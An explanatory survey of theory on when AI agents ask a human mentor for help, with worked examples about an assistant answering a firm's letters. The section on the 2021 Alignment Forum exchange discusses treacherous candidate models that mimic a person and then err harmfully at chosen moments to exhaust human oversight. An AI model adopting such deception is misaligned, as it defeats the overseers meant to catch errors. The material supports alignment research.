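# Whether AI agents ask humans for help less often as they become more capable

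## What it means for an agent to ask less often

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as sending a message, running code or placing an order. Most current agents run on large language models. AI safety researchers have proposed agents that hand a decision to a trusted human whenever they are unsure what to do, and have proved limits on how often such an agent does this. They hope the human will prevent serious mistakes while the agent learns, and later spend little time helping it. It is hard to settle whether this happens, partly because "asks less" and "more capable" each have several meanings, and a result that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

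### An assistant and its manager

Suppose an AI assistant answers letters for a firm that sells laboratory equipment. The letters arrive one at a time, and for each one the assistant can grant a refund, offer a discount, refuse, or send the matter to the lawyers. It can also pass the letter to the manager, who then picks the action. The manager is the *mentor*, the trusted person or policy that chooses the action when the agent asks (some papers write demonstrator, advisor or expert). A *query* is a hand-over that the assistant itself starts. If the manager reads the outgoing post and steps in unasked, or sets the software to require approval for every letter, that also takes the manager's time, but it is not a query. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions the agent makes over the period of interest, which here is the number of letters. The *query rate* is the number of queries divided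 by the number of decisions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The manager has one, even if the manager could never write it down. The assistant has to work it out from answers. In the design of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the agent starts with a list of candidate policies, the *policy class*, and a *prior*, which is a probability for each candidate before any answer has come in. The share that the prior gives to the manager's true policy is its *prior weight*. Each answer then shifts the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the *posterior*:

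$$w(\pi \mid \text{history}) \propto w(\pi) \prod_{\text{queries } k} \pi(a_k \mid \text{history before } k)$$

Here $w(\pi)$ is the prior on candidate $\pi$, and $a_k$ is the action the manager chose at query $k$. Suppose the two candidates are a lenient manager who refunds nine late deliveries in ten and a strict one who refunds three in ten, each with a prior of one half. The assistant asks about a late delivery and the manager refunds it, which raises the posterior on "lenient" to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second refund raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.96. Only queries change the posterior, because the letters the assistant answers alone provide no evidence about the manager. If the list of candidates doesn't include the manager's real policy, the assistant can become confident in a wrong one. Theorists call the assumption that the list includes the real policy *realizability*,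 and Cohen and colleagues concede that it fails in many real settings.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) defines an agent's *regret* as its mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both begin from the same starting state and then act separately. Regret therefore includes the lasting effects of the agent's mistakes. If the assistant insults the firm's largest client in the first week and the client leaves, its results are compared with those of a firm the manager ran from the first day, so the lost client counts for the rest of the horizon. Compared instead with a manager who took over the following Monday, the assistant might do perfectly well from then on, because the client would already be gone for the manager too.

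### Why the agent asks at all

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trial and error, trying every kind of action and dropping whatever does badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this works only if no single mistake is ruinous. The usual goal is for average regret per decision to go to zero, but this hides the problem. If each letter's loss has a fixed ceiling, one letter in a million that bankrupts the firm barely changes the average. They therefore require total regret to go to zero as well.

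A letter can't be taken back once it is sent. Cohen and colleagues use almost the same example, a software company's sales rep who emails potential clients. A relationship with a real client can't be restarted after a blunder, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients want. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its Claude models, reports that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. Its example of such an action was sending an email to a customer. Such actions are rare across all agents, but they make up most of what the firm's assistant does.

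No strategy gets around this difficulty without outside help. An agent may face two actions it has never taken, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing observable to tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent may miss the high reward if it tries neither action, but trying one risks low reward forever.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a harsher result about agents that do explore. It considers agents that, in any environment a computer could simulate, are guaranteed to eventually perform optimally from whatever situation they are then in. An agent with the strong form of this guarantee has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach.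 If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. The paper's proposed remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor.

An assistant that asked about every letter would have no regret, but it would be useless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) also notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. An assistant that never asks satisfies any limit on queries while it loses the firm's clients. A limit on queries is therefore interesting only alongside a limit on regret for the same agent under the same assumptions.

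### Finite, sublinear, or merely tending to zero

The prediction that the assistant will ask less and less could mean that its total number of queries is *finite*, with a fixed cap however many letters arrive. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must either answer correctly or reply "I don't know" and receive the answer. If the manager always follows one of 50 listed rules, the paper's enumeration method needs at most 49 queries. Those queries could come early or late because the paper lets an adversary choose the inputs, so the last one could fall on letter 60 or on letter 900,000.

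A weaker prediction is that the total is *sublinear* in T, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so queries per letter go to zero as T grows. The agent may still never stop asking. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their imitator, and both papers by Plaut with Russell and others use sublinear queries as the test of a "self-sufficient" agent. Totals of $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{0.9}$ are both sublinear, but at a thousand letters the first is about 32 queries and the second is about 500.

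In the model of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the agent knows T in advance and can set its behaviour accordingly. "As T grows" therefore refers to separate deployments of increasing length, such as one assistant engaged for a thousand letters and another engaged for a million. The theorem's limit on queries is a smaller share of the total for the longer job. This does not imply that the second assistant asks less about its last thousand letters than about its first thousand.

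The weakest prediction is that the chance of asking about a given letter tends to zero at an unspecified rate. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove this for an agent that pursues reward cautiously. A chance of $1/\log_2(t+1)$ at letter t tends to zero, but is still 10% at letter 1,000 and 5% at letter 1,000,000. The prediction also allows a chance that stays at one half for the first million letters and then falls toward zero.

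| Prediction | Example | Queries at T = 1,000 | Queries at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite total | at most 49 | 49 (4.9%) | 49 (0.005%) |
| Sublinear total | $\sqrt{T}$ | 32 (3.2%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Sublinear total | $T^{0.9}$ | 501 (50%) | about 251,000 (25%) |
| Chance tends to zero | $1/\log_2(t+1)$ at letter t | about 123 (12%) | about 54,500 (5.5%) |
| Chance tends to zero | one half until letter 1,000,000 | about 500 (50%) | about 500,000 (50%) |

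The two sublinear rows make the theorems look slightly stronger than they are, because they leave out the constant factor. For example, a limit of $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear, but at T = 1,000 it allows 31,623 queries about 1,000 letters, which doesn't restrict the agent at all. It drops below one query per letter only after the millionth letter. A finite total can also be too high to matter. If the list holds ten million candidate rules, the enumeration method's cap is one short of ten million. For a real firm, the size of the limit over the number of letters it expects to handle therefore matters more than the kind of limit.

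### Per decision, per task, per hour

The theorems measure queries per decision. The manager is more likely to notice the total queries per hour from all their assistants, and one number can rise while the other falls. Suppose the firm runs one assistant in its first year, on short tasks such as handling a single complaint. By the third year it runs ten, on longer tasks such as conducting a whole supply negotiation.

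| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per task | 10 | 100 |
| Queries per decision | 10% | 2% |
| Queries per task | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks per hour, all assistants | 4 | 30 |
| Queries per hour | 4 | 60 |

The query rate per decision has fallen by four-fifths, but queries per task have doubled. The manager now has one minute for each question and no time for anything else. To keep the load at four questions an hour, the assistants would have needed to cut their rate per decision to about 0.13%, one seventy-fifth of the first-year figure.

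An agent's rate of asking for help can also depend on what counts as a decision. Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on a toy travel agency whose clients want restaurant recommendations. Over 20 runs, it averaged 487 queries in 32,768 time steps, or 1.5%. But no client had asked for anything on five of every eight steps, so the imitator had nothing to decide on those steps. If only the steps with a request are counted, the rate is about 4%.

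*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the demand that several agents place on one person's time. In its running example, each agent handles one purchase for the same procurement manager, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. An agent that lacks a specification can search old orders for it, ask the manager, or do work that does not depend on it. The paper finds that a question an agent could have answered from the records may hold up another agent's question that only the manager can answer, so the delay a question causes depends on which other agents are waiting. It also finds that an agent with more independent work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the manager can reply while it works. Longer tasks can therefore raise the demand on the manager even when the agent is no less confident.

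### What grows when capability grows

"More capable" can mean having more *experience in one setting*. The model and the firm stay the same, but the assistant has seen more of the manager's answers. In the refund example, this is the move from 0.50 to 0.96.

It can also mean a *better model on the same tasks*. The firm replaces the model that runs the assistant but keeps the assistant's job the same. The new assistant would probably ask less, since it might infer the manager's habits from fewer answers or find an old letter that answers its question. It might also ask more, if it notices ambiguities its predecessor missed.

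The remaining possibility is a *better model on harder tasks*. Once the assistant handles refunds well, the firm gives it contracts and disputes with suppliers. This is closer to what people do with better tools, and some evidence supports it. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) examined 200,000 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in February and August 2025. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

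So harder work does not have to mean more human input per task. But this counts all human turns, including instructions and corrections that people volunteered, and the data come from staff at the company that makes the model. The company's 2026 analysis of the agent's own questions found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two results are compatible, because harder tasks may draw more questions from any given model while each new model asks fewer at every level of difficulty. The total number of questions then depends on which effect is larger.

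The theorems cover experience in one setting, where T grows while the mentor's policy and the policy class stay the same. Using a better model on the same letters is closer to improving the prior, or the sense of which letters resemble each other, than to increasing T, and it would change the size of the limit. The worries about asking mainly concern harder tasks, where the assistant may learn almost nothing about an indemnity clause from a hundred answers about refunds. The theorems can still apply to such tasks, because Cohen and colleagues let the environment change in any way. But their realizability assumption then requires that, before the assistant has seen a contract, some candidate on its original list describe how the manager handles them.

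## Counting the questions needed to rule out wrong guesses

The simplest argument that an agent eventually runs out of questions is that every answer rules something out. Suppose the manager follows one fixed rule, so that the same letter always gets the same action, and the assistant has a list of N candidate rules that includes the manager's. The assistant asks whenever the remaining rules disagree about a letter and acts alone when they all agree. After each answer, it crosses off every rule that would have given a different action. It never acts wrongly, because the manager's rule always stays on the list. Each question removes at least one rule, because two rules that disagree can't both match the answer. The assistant therefore asks at most N − 1 questions, since after that many only the manager's rule is left.

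With 1,024 rules the cap is 1,023 queries, but the assistant may need far fewer. Suppose letters come in ten kinds, such as late deliveries, broken glassware and duplicate invoices, and the manager either always refunds a given kind or never does. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. Half of them grant a refund for broken glassware and half refuse it, so asking the manager about the first such letter rules out 512. Asking about a second kind leaves 256, and after the assistant has asked about all ten kinds, only one rule remains.

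Now suppose the firm has 1,024 clients, and the manager has a private agreement with exactly one of them, whose complaints go to the lawyers. There are again 1,024 possible rules, one for each client who might have the agreement. When a client first writes, the complaint goes to the lawyers under one rule and gets an ordinary reply under all the others. If the manager sends an ordinary reply, the assistant can cross off only one rule. It may need as many as 1,023 queries to find the client with the agreement, or about 512 on average if clients first write in random order.

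This is the enumeration method from Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework. Memorising every answer also meets the framework's requirements, and takes at most one query per distinct input. The paper compares the two methods using the example of a bar with n regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups to memorise but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so crossing off pairs needs at most 379 queries. A few queries can be enough even when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, if the quantity to predict is the distance from the input to an unknown point on a map, three answers are enough to locate the point.

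### Mistakes are easier to limit than questions

Much of the older theory concerns learners that can't ask questions. They must answer every time, are told the right answer afterwards, and try to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a learner starts with N possible rules and always gives the answer that most of the remaining rules support. Each mistake rules out at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 rules. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) describes this as the oldest bound in online learning.

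The exact number for a given list of rules is called its *Littlestone dimension*, after Littlestone (1988), *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can force, whatever the learner does. The opponent chooses the letters and declares every answer wrong, but some listed rule must always fit all the declarations so far. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, and at least one learner never makes more.

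The Littlestone dimension is 1 for the firm with the private agreement. The assistant treats every client as ordinary until it is wrong once, and then it knows who has the agreement. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a list of this form to show how much the two counts can differ. A learner that guesses makes one mistake, while one that must never be wrong needs N − 1 queries. But the guesser's one mistake falls on the client with the agreement, and it could be ruinous.

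An agent that must never make a mistake needs a different measure, the *eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of letters in which, for each letter, some listed rule agrees with the manager about all the earlier letters but disagrees about that one. Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* that when a learner's unassisted actions must always be correct, the eluder dimension is exactly the smallest number of queries it can guarantee. Li and colleagues had listed finding such a dimension as an open problem when they introduced KWIK in 2008.

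The eluder dimension is a worst case over the order in which letters arrive, and that order can greatly change the number of queries. Suppose the manager grants refund claims up to some limit between 0 and 1,023 pounds, which again makes 1,024 possible rules, and suppose the limit is 1,023. If claims arrive in increasing order, one for each amount from 1 to 1,023 pounds, the assistant has to ask about all 1,023, because the limit could lie just below each new claim. If the same claims arrive in random order, the assistant asks only when a claim is larger than all the earlier ones, which happens about 7.5 times on average.

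| The manager's rule, from a list of 1,024 | Most mistakes if the assistant always guesses | Most queries if it may never be wrong | Most queries if it may be wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds some of ten kinds of letter | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Has an agreement with one client | 1 | 1,023 | 0 |
| Refunds up to a limit | 10 | 1,023 | about 45 |

The last column follows from a method of Sayedi and colleagues. In its simplest form, with 1,024 rules, the assistant goes with the majority answer if fewer than 32 of the remaining rules give a different one, and asks otherwise. Each query then removes at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 32 queries before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, which the assistant can work through one by one. Adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks reduces the total number of queries to about 45, and allowing four mistakes reduces it to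 20. These reductions depend on someone telling the assistant when it has made a mistake. An assistant that hears from the manager only when it asks might repeat the mistake indefinitely.

All of these counts also assume that the manager's rule is on the list. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) considers a manager who follows a listed rule except on a few letters. It shows that for some finite lists, any learner with a finite cap on its questions must make at least as many mistakes as there are exceptions. In these cases, even one exception means the learner can't guarantee that it will never act wrongly.

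### The 2021 exchange over the worst case

Michael Cohen announced the theorem about an imitating agent in February 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post concerned wrong candidates that have aims of their own. A search for a program that predicts a person well might find one that predicts correctly as long as that serves its aims, then predicts something harmful when the error would serve them. Participants in the discussion called such candidates *malign* or *treacherous*. Cohen proposed that the agent ask for help whenever plausible candidates disagree, so that a harmful prediction would trigger a question before it could do damage.

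Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a case in which this takes a great many questions. There are N candidates, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad candidate dissents and the rest are correct. So at every decision, the agent sees one candidate disagreeing with all the others, and it can't tell when the majority is catastrophically wrong. Christiano concluded that it has to ask every time. In the case as stated, the agent can stop asking after the decision where the majority is wrong, because the answer rules out every bad candidate, but that decision may come last. The case has the same structure as that of the client with the private agreement, except that a mistake causes a catastrophe instead of a wrong reply.

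If all N candidates start out equally likely, the true one has a prior weight of 1/N, so the number of questions grows as one over the prior weight. Christiano had hoped it would grow only as the logarithm of that figure, as the majority-following learner's mistakes do. He guessed that a correct model of a person has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. At that weight, a logarithmic limit would be 10¹⁴ questions, already more than people could ever answer, and a limit of one over the prior weight would be $2^{10^{14}}$.

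Cohen accepted the example and added that the paper's bound was even worse, but called the situation "pretty preposterous" as a model of the real world, where observations carry a lot of information. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of Cohen's comment, at least half of the candidates that began with more weight than the truth would have predicted some other text. As long as observations keep cutting the list by such fractions, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Cohen granted that this phase might end, leaving candidates that predict people well but err on purpose, each at a different time. The relevant quantity would then be the weight of these treacherous candidates relative to the true one, which Cohen expected to be far smaller than $2^{10^{14}}$.

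Christiano answered that the phase must end if there are any treacherous candidates. A competent treacherous candidate would match the person on all ordinary data, so that data could never rule it out.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, turned this into a rule for which the number of questions can be counted. It assumes that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each candidate predicts one of them with certainty. The malign candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true candidate has a prior weight of at least δ. The agent first discards every candidate whose prior weight is below δ. At each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that predict 0, giving p₀, and of those that predict 1, giving p₁. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, the agent takes the action with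 the larger total; otherwise, it asks for help.

The rule works because the malign candidates together can move the totals by at most ε. If p₀ is ahead by more than that, action 0 would still have won with every malign candidate removed. When the agent does ask, the totals are within ε of each other, so while they are large the answer removes about half the surviving weight. That can happen about log(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is down to roughly ε. From then on each query removes at least one candidate of weight δ or more, which allows about ε/δ further queries. The total is roughly

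$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and at most 16 are malign, ε is 1/64 and δ is 1/1,024, so the formula gives about 6 + 16 = 22 queries. In Christiano's case, nearly every candidate is malign, so ε is close to 1 and the formula gives about 1,024 queries.

Unlike the method of crossing off rules, Kosoy's method lets the agent act while the remaining candidates disagree, so the agent can make mistakes. Kosoy's method is safe only if acting on the benign candidates never does serious harm. Kosoy called a similar assumption "cheating" elsewhere in the thread, because a series of actions can be dangerous even when each one comes from a different harmless candidate.

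Christiano agreed that the rule settles the count when the person's behaviour is deterministic, but questioned the size of ε/δ, giving "significant probability" to a value of 2¹⁰⁰ or more in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The reasoning assumes a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a good model of a person takes a trillion bits, a treacherous program could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, a difference of one part in ten billion, and would then start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. At a billion questions a second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 40 trillion years.

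Cohen objected that a single candidate with too much weight takes only one question to rule out, however large that weight is, since one answer removes it. Christiano replied that a program 100 bits shorter than the intended one can be padded with useless bits in about 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and every padded version is still as simple as the intended program. Cohen conceded this, but his best guess was that treacherous programs are longer, because each has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano countered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for example if it writes out a longer program and then runs it.

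Nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure ε/δ, and Kosoy acknowledged that the two limits would be hard to determine. Kosoy first argued that the ratio should be small, then withdrew the argument and sketched a different prior meant to make it small. Christiano found that approach "scary" because any remaining gap between the written prior and a good one might be exploitable. Christiano added that the rule compares many candidates at every step, whereas efficient systems would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so the computation needed for each action could also rise by a factor of ε/δ.

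Christiano and Cohen disagree partly because they count different things. Christiano imagined people who will answer a billion questions in all. A billion treacherous candidates, each erring at a different moment, could use up that limit. Cohen cared about the share of decisions on which the agent asks, and counted a long delay before each attempted betrayal as a success. If the candidates err rarely and at widely separated times, the agent can ask very rarely even though it never stops asking. Cohen also doubted that the candidates would spread out their errors, because some moments are much better for causing harm than others, and no single candidate gains by choosing a worse moment so that the people run out of patience.

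### When the mentor's answers vary

A real manager doesn't treat identical letters the same way every time, so one answer makes a rule less likely without ruling it out. A candidate can also do harm by shifting probabilities slightly. Christiano expected this to square the ε/δ term in Kosoy's count, so 2¹⁰⁰ would become 2²⁰⁰.

The KWIK paper works out the simplest noisy case, a biased coin. If the learner could see the coin's probability of heads directly, one query would be enough. When it sees only the results of tosses, the paper's formula requires 738 of them to be 95% sure of the probability to within five percentage points. An assistant estimating how often its manager refunds late deliveries would need just as many examples for the same precision. It often doesn't need that precision, however. If it only has to take the manager's usual action, it doesn't matter whether the manager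 refunds 85% or 95% of late deliveries.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, build a learner on this observation. The expert gives noisy answers, and the learner tries to match the action the expert would choose most often. The *margin* of a letter is the probability of that action minus the probability of the runner-up. A manager who refunds 90% of the time and otherwise refuses has a margin of 0.8, and one who refunds 52% of the time has a margin of 0.04. For each letter, the learner estimates the margin, then calculates how far any model that fits the earlier answers could differ from its estimate. It asks the expert only if a difference of that size could change the preferred action. This is called *selective sampling* because the learner selects which examples to have labelled.

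The number of queries over T letters is at most about

$$T_m + \frac{R \cdot E}{m^2}$$

for any choice of margin m, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $T_m$ is the number of letters whose margin is m or less, which are the near-ties. E is the eluder dimension, in a version that ignores small differences between models. R measures how much worse the learner's running predictions are than those of the best model on the list, and for a finite list it is about the natural logarithm of N.

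Suppose the manager takes the favoured action at least 60% of the time on every letter, so no margin is below 0.2. With 1,024 models, R is about 7. An eluder dimension of 10, as with the ten kinds of letter, gives about 1,700 queries, and an eluder dimension of 1,023 gives about 177,000. Noise has multiplied both earlier counts by more than 170. If the manager takes the favoured action 90% of the time, the figures fall to about 110 and 11,000. When the manager has clear habits, the total is still close to finite, because it stays nearly flat as T grows.

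Near-ties can make the bound on queries grow in proportion to T. If the manager is evenly torn over one letter in 50, $T_m$ is at least 2% of all letters however small m is, and the learner may keep asking about those letters forever. These questions are not always a harmless waste. The margin measures how steady the manager is, not how much is at stake, so a near-tie can be over an important decision, such as whether to sue the firm's largest supplier.

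If letters arrive independently from a fixed distribution, no adversary can arrange them in the worst order, and Sekhari and colleagues can replace the eluder dimension with a quantity that is never larger. If the share of letters with a margin below m is also at most proportional to m, the bound on queries grows as $T^{2/3}$. For a million letters, that is 10,000 queries, or 1%, ignoring factors that depend on the list.

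The paper also proves that no method can avoid this dependence on the list in general. Its lower bound uses the *star number*, which *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes roughly as the number of "singletons" that fit inside a class. Singletons are candidates that each differ from the truth at exactly one point of some set, as the rules about the private agreement do. Sekhari and colleagues construct a list of $\sqrt{T}$ models for which any learner that makes fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ queries has regret of at least $\sqrt{T}$ in some case, even though the expert's margin is always clear. With a million letters, that means at least a thousand queries or a thousand extra errors.

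The lower bound matches the upper bound only where the star number is close to the eluder dimension, as it is for many common classes. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two quantities can be far apart for threshold rules like the refund limit, where the star number is 2 but the eluder dimension grows with the number of possible limits.

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks in which each action affects the next situation. For some of these tasks, a learner that only watches a noisy expert needs a number of demonstrations that grows as 2 to the power of the task's length, even though the expert's preferences are clear. A learner that can ask questions avoids this. The extended bound counts only the near-ties that the expert would have met by always taking the favoured action, so a human driver's uncertainty about emergencies that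 good driving avoids does not add to it. In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learner performed as well as methods that ask at every step, with far fewer queries. However, each attempt at the task has a fixed length, and the learner then starts again from a new initial state. The firm's assistant can't start again in this way.

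## An imitator whose questions thin out without ending

Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator for an assistant that can't start again. Earlier proofs about imitation had assumed that the task restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Here the letters arrive in one unbroken sequence. The manager's policy can be random and can change over the years, as long as it is on the assistant's list of candidates. The list can be infinite, and one of the paper's examples includes every policy that a program can compute in linear time, with a prior that favours shorter programs. Because a single answer can't rule out a random policy, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than a cap on queries.

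### How the imitator decides

For each letter, the imitator first updates its posterior, using only the letters it has asked about. It then chooses which candidates to take seriously, using a number α between 0 and 1 that its designers set in advance. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps the one in nth place if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n).$$

Suppose α is 0.1 and four candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The second candidate needs at least 0.09, a tenth of the top two's combined weight, and has 0.3, so it stays. The third needs 0.098, a tenth of the top three's combined weight, and has only 0.08, so the imitator ignores it and the fourth for this letter. Either can return later if new answers raise its weight. At most 1/α candidates can pass this test, because the nth candidate never holds more than 1/n of the top n's combined weight.

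The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it. Unless these candidates agree completely, the results add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the manager with the probability left over. For a late delivery, with the lenient and strict candidates from the refund example both still in the running, the calculation is:

| | Refund | Refuse | Ask the manager |
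|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient candidate | 90% | 10% | |
| Strict candidate | 30% | 70% | |
| The assistant | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The 60% doesn't depend on how likely the assistant thinks each candidate is. Even if it is 98% sure that the manager is lenient, it still asks about 60% of late deliveries as long as the strict candidate passes the α test. Once the strict candidate fails, the query probability drops straight to zero. If the two candidates start equally likely and the manager is lenient, the strict candidate takes about 6 answers on average to fail with α at 0.01, and about 41 with α at 10⁻¹⁴.

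The minimum makes the assistant cautious. If the manager's true policy is among the candidates that passed, the assistant never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the manager would, so it never takes one the manager would always avoid. Counting the letters that the manager decides, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the manager alone, where θ is the query probability. In the example, a lenient manager refuses 10% of the time. The assistant refuses in 10% of cases on its own, and the manager refuses in another 6% of cases when asked, for a total of 16%, or 1.6 times the manager's own rate.

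### What the theorem limits

Let θ_t be the query probability at letter t, |A| the number of available actions, and w the prior weight of the manager's true policy. The paper's Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le S, \qquad S = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

An infinite sum of cubed query probabilities can stay finite only if those probabilities tend to zero. The theorem implies two limits that are easier to interpret.

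For any threshold ε, each letter on which the assistant's chance of asking is above ε adds more than ε³ to the sum, so the expected number of such letters is at most S/ε³. For example, the expected number of letters on which that chance is above 10% is at most 1,000 × S. The theorem doesn't restrict when these letters come.

The other limit concerns the number of queries. If the cubes of T numbers add up to S, the numbers themselves add up to the most when they are all equal. Each is then $(S/T)^{1/3}$, so

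$$\text{expected queries in the first } T \text{ letters} \le S^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Cohen and colleagues derive the same inequality as a step in proving another theorem. The total number of queries grows sublinearly, but the limit on the average per letter falls slowly, halving only when the number of letters grows eightfold. The limit has no effect until T exceeds S, because before then it allows more than one query per letter.

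The total number of queries may be infinite; in the paper's words, the bound "allows infinite querying". This can happen with only two candidates. Suppose they disagree about how often the manager grants refunds, one putting the rate above 50% and the other the same amount below, and the gap between their rates at letter t is $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. The gap is 50 percentage points on the first letter, 5 on the hundredth and half a point on the ten-thousandth. The query probability equals the gap, so on average the assistant asks about 1,000 questions in the first million letters and 10,000 in the first hundred million, and the total keeps growing without limit. The assistant almost certainly never determines which candidate is right, because the later answers carry so little information. On average, all the answers it ever gets contain less evidence in total than a single answer about a late delivery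 in the earlier example.

By that stage, following the wrong candidate would hardly change what the assistant does, so these questions are nearly worthless, but the manager still has to answer them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using the imitator to restrain language models that pursue reward. They call the rate at which its questions decline encouraging, but say the continuing need for human oversight may be a "significant drawback".

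### Why the probability is cubed

When two candidates differ by an amount d over some letter, the manager's answer provides evidence roughly proportional to d². The assistant gets that answer only if it asks, which it does with probability about d, so the expected evidence per letter is about d³. A wrong candidate can remain in contention only until a limited amount of evidence has built up against it, so the sum of d³ over all letters must be finite.

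The formal proof starts with a learner that sees the manager's choice on every letter. If this learner averages the predictions of its n highest-ranked candidates, weighted by their posteriors, the squared errors of the average add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation. The nth candidate's prediction can be calculated from two such averages, one with it and one without. If that candidate holds a share of at least α, its squared errors can exceed those of the averages by a factor of about 1/α². Up to 1/α candidates can meet this threshold, which raises the factor to 1/α³. Taking the minimum for every action adds a factor of |A|. The result is a bound on the total squared disagreement for this learner. The imitator sees the manager's choice only with probability θ_t, and this extra factor turns the squares into cubes.

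The resulting bound is very loose. With the 1,024 equally likely fixed rules from the previous section, two actions, and α set to a hundredth of w, every rule that fits the answers so far passes the α test, so the imitator behaves like the learner that crosses off rules and asks at most 1,023 questions. Its query probability is always zero or one, so the sum of cubes equals the number of queries, for which the theorem gives a limit of 5 × 10¹⁹.

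S also becomes a looser bound as the list grows. The next theorem requires α to be smaller than w, so S grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Doubling the number of equally likely rules doubles the cap for the crossing-off learner, but multiplies S by at least 16 if α shrinks in proportion to w. Christiano's hard case shows that some lists require a number of questions proportional to 1/w, but it doesn't justify the other three powers of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and their proof "fairly circuitous", and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

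### The trade between safety and questions

A larger α makes S smaller, but it can make the imitator discard the correct candidate. Suppose α is 0.2, the manager is lenient, and the two candidates start out equally likely. One time in ten, the manager refuses the first refund the assistant asks about. When that happens, the posterior on "lenient" drops to 12.5%, which fails the test and leaves only the strict candidate. If all the letters are about late deliveries, the assistant never asks again and never learns it was wrong. Including other unlucky sequences, the assistant makes this mistake about 12% of the time.

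Theorem 2 limits this risk. The probability that the manager's true policy passes the α test at every step, forever, is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

For the assistant above, this allows a failure rate of up to 40%. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the limit to 2%. The proof uses the inverse of the posterior on the true policy, which never rises on average. In the example, this inverse starts at 2. After the first answer it is 1.33 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, so its average is still 2. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the inverse to the price of a share that never makes money on average. If such a share had more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying it and waiting for the rise.

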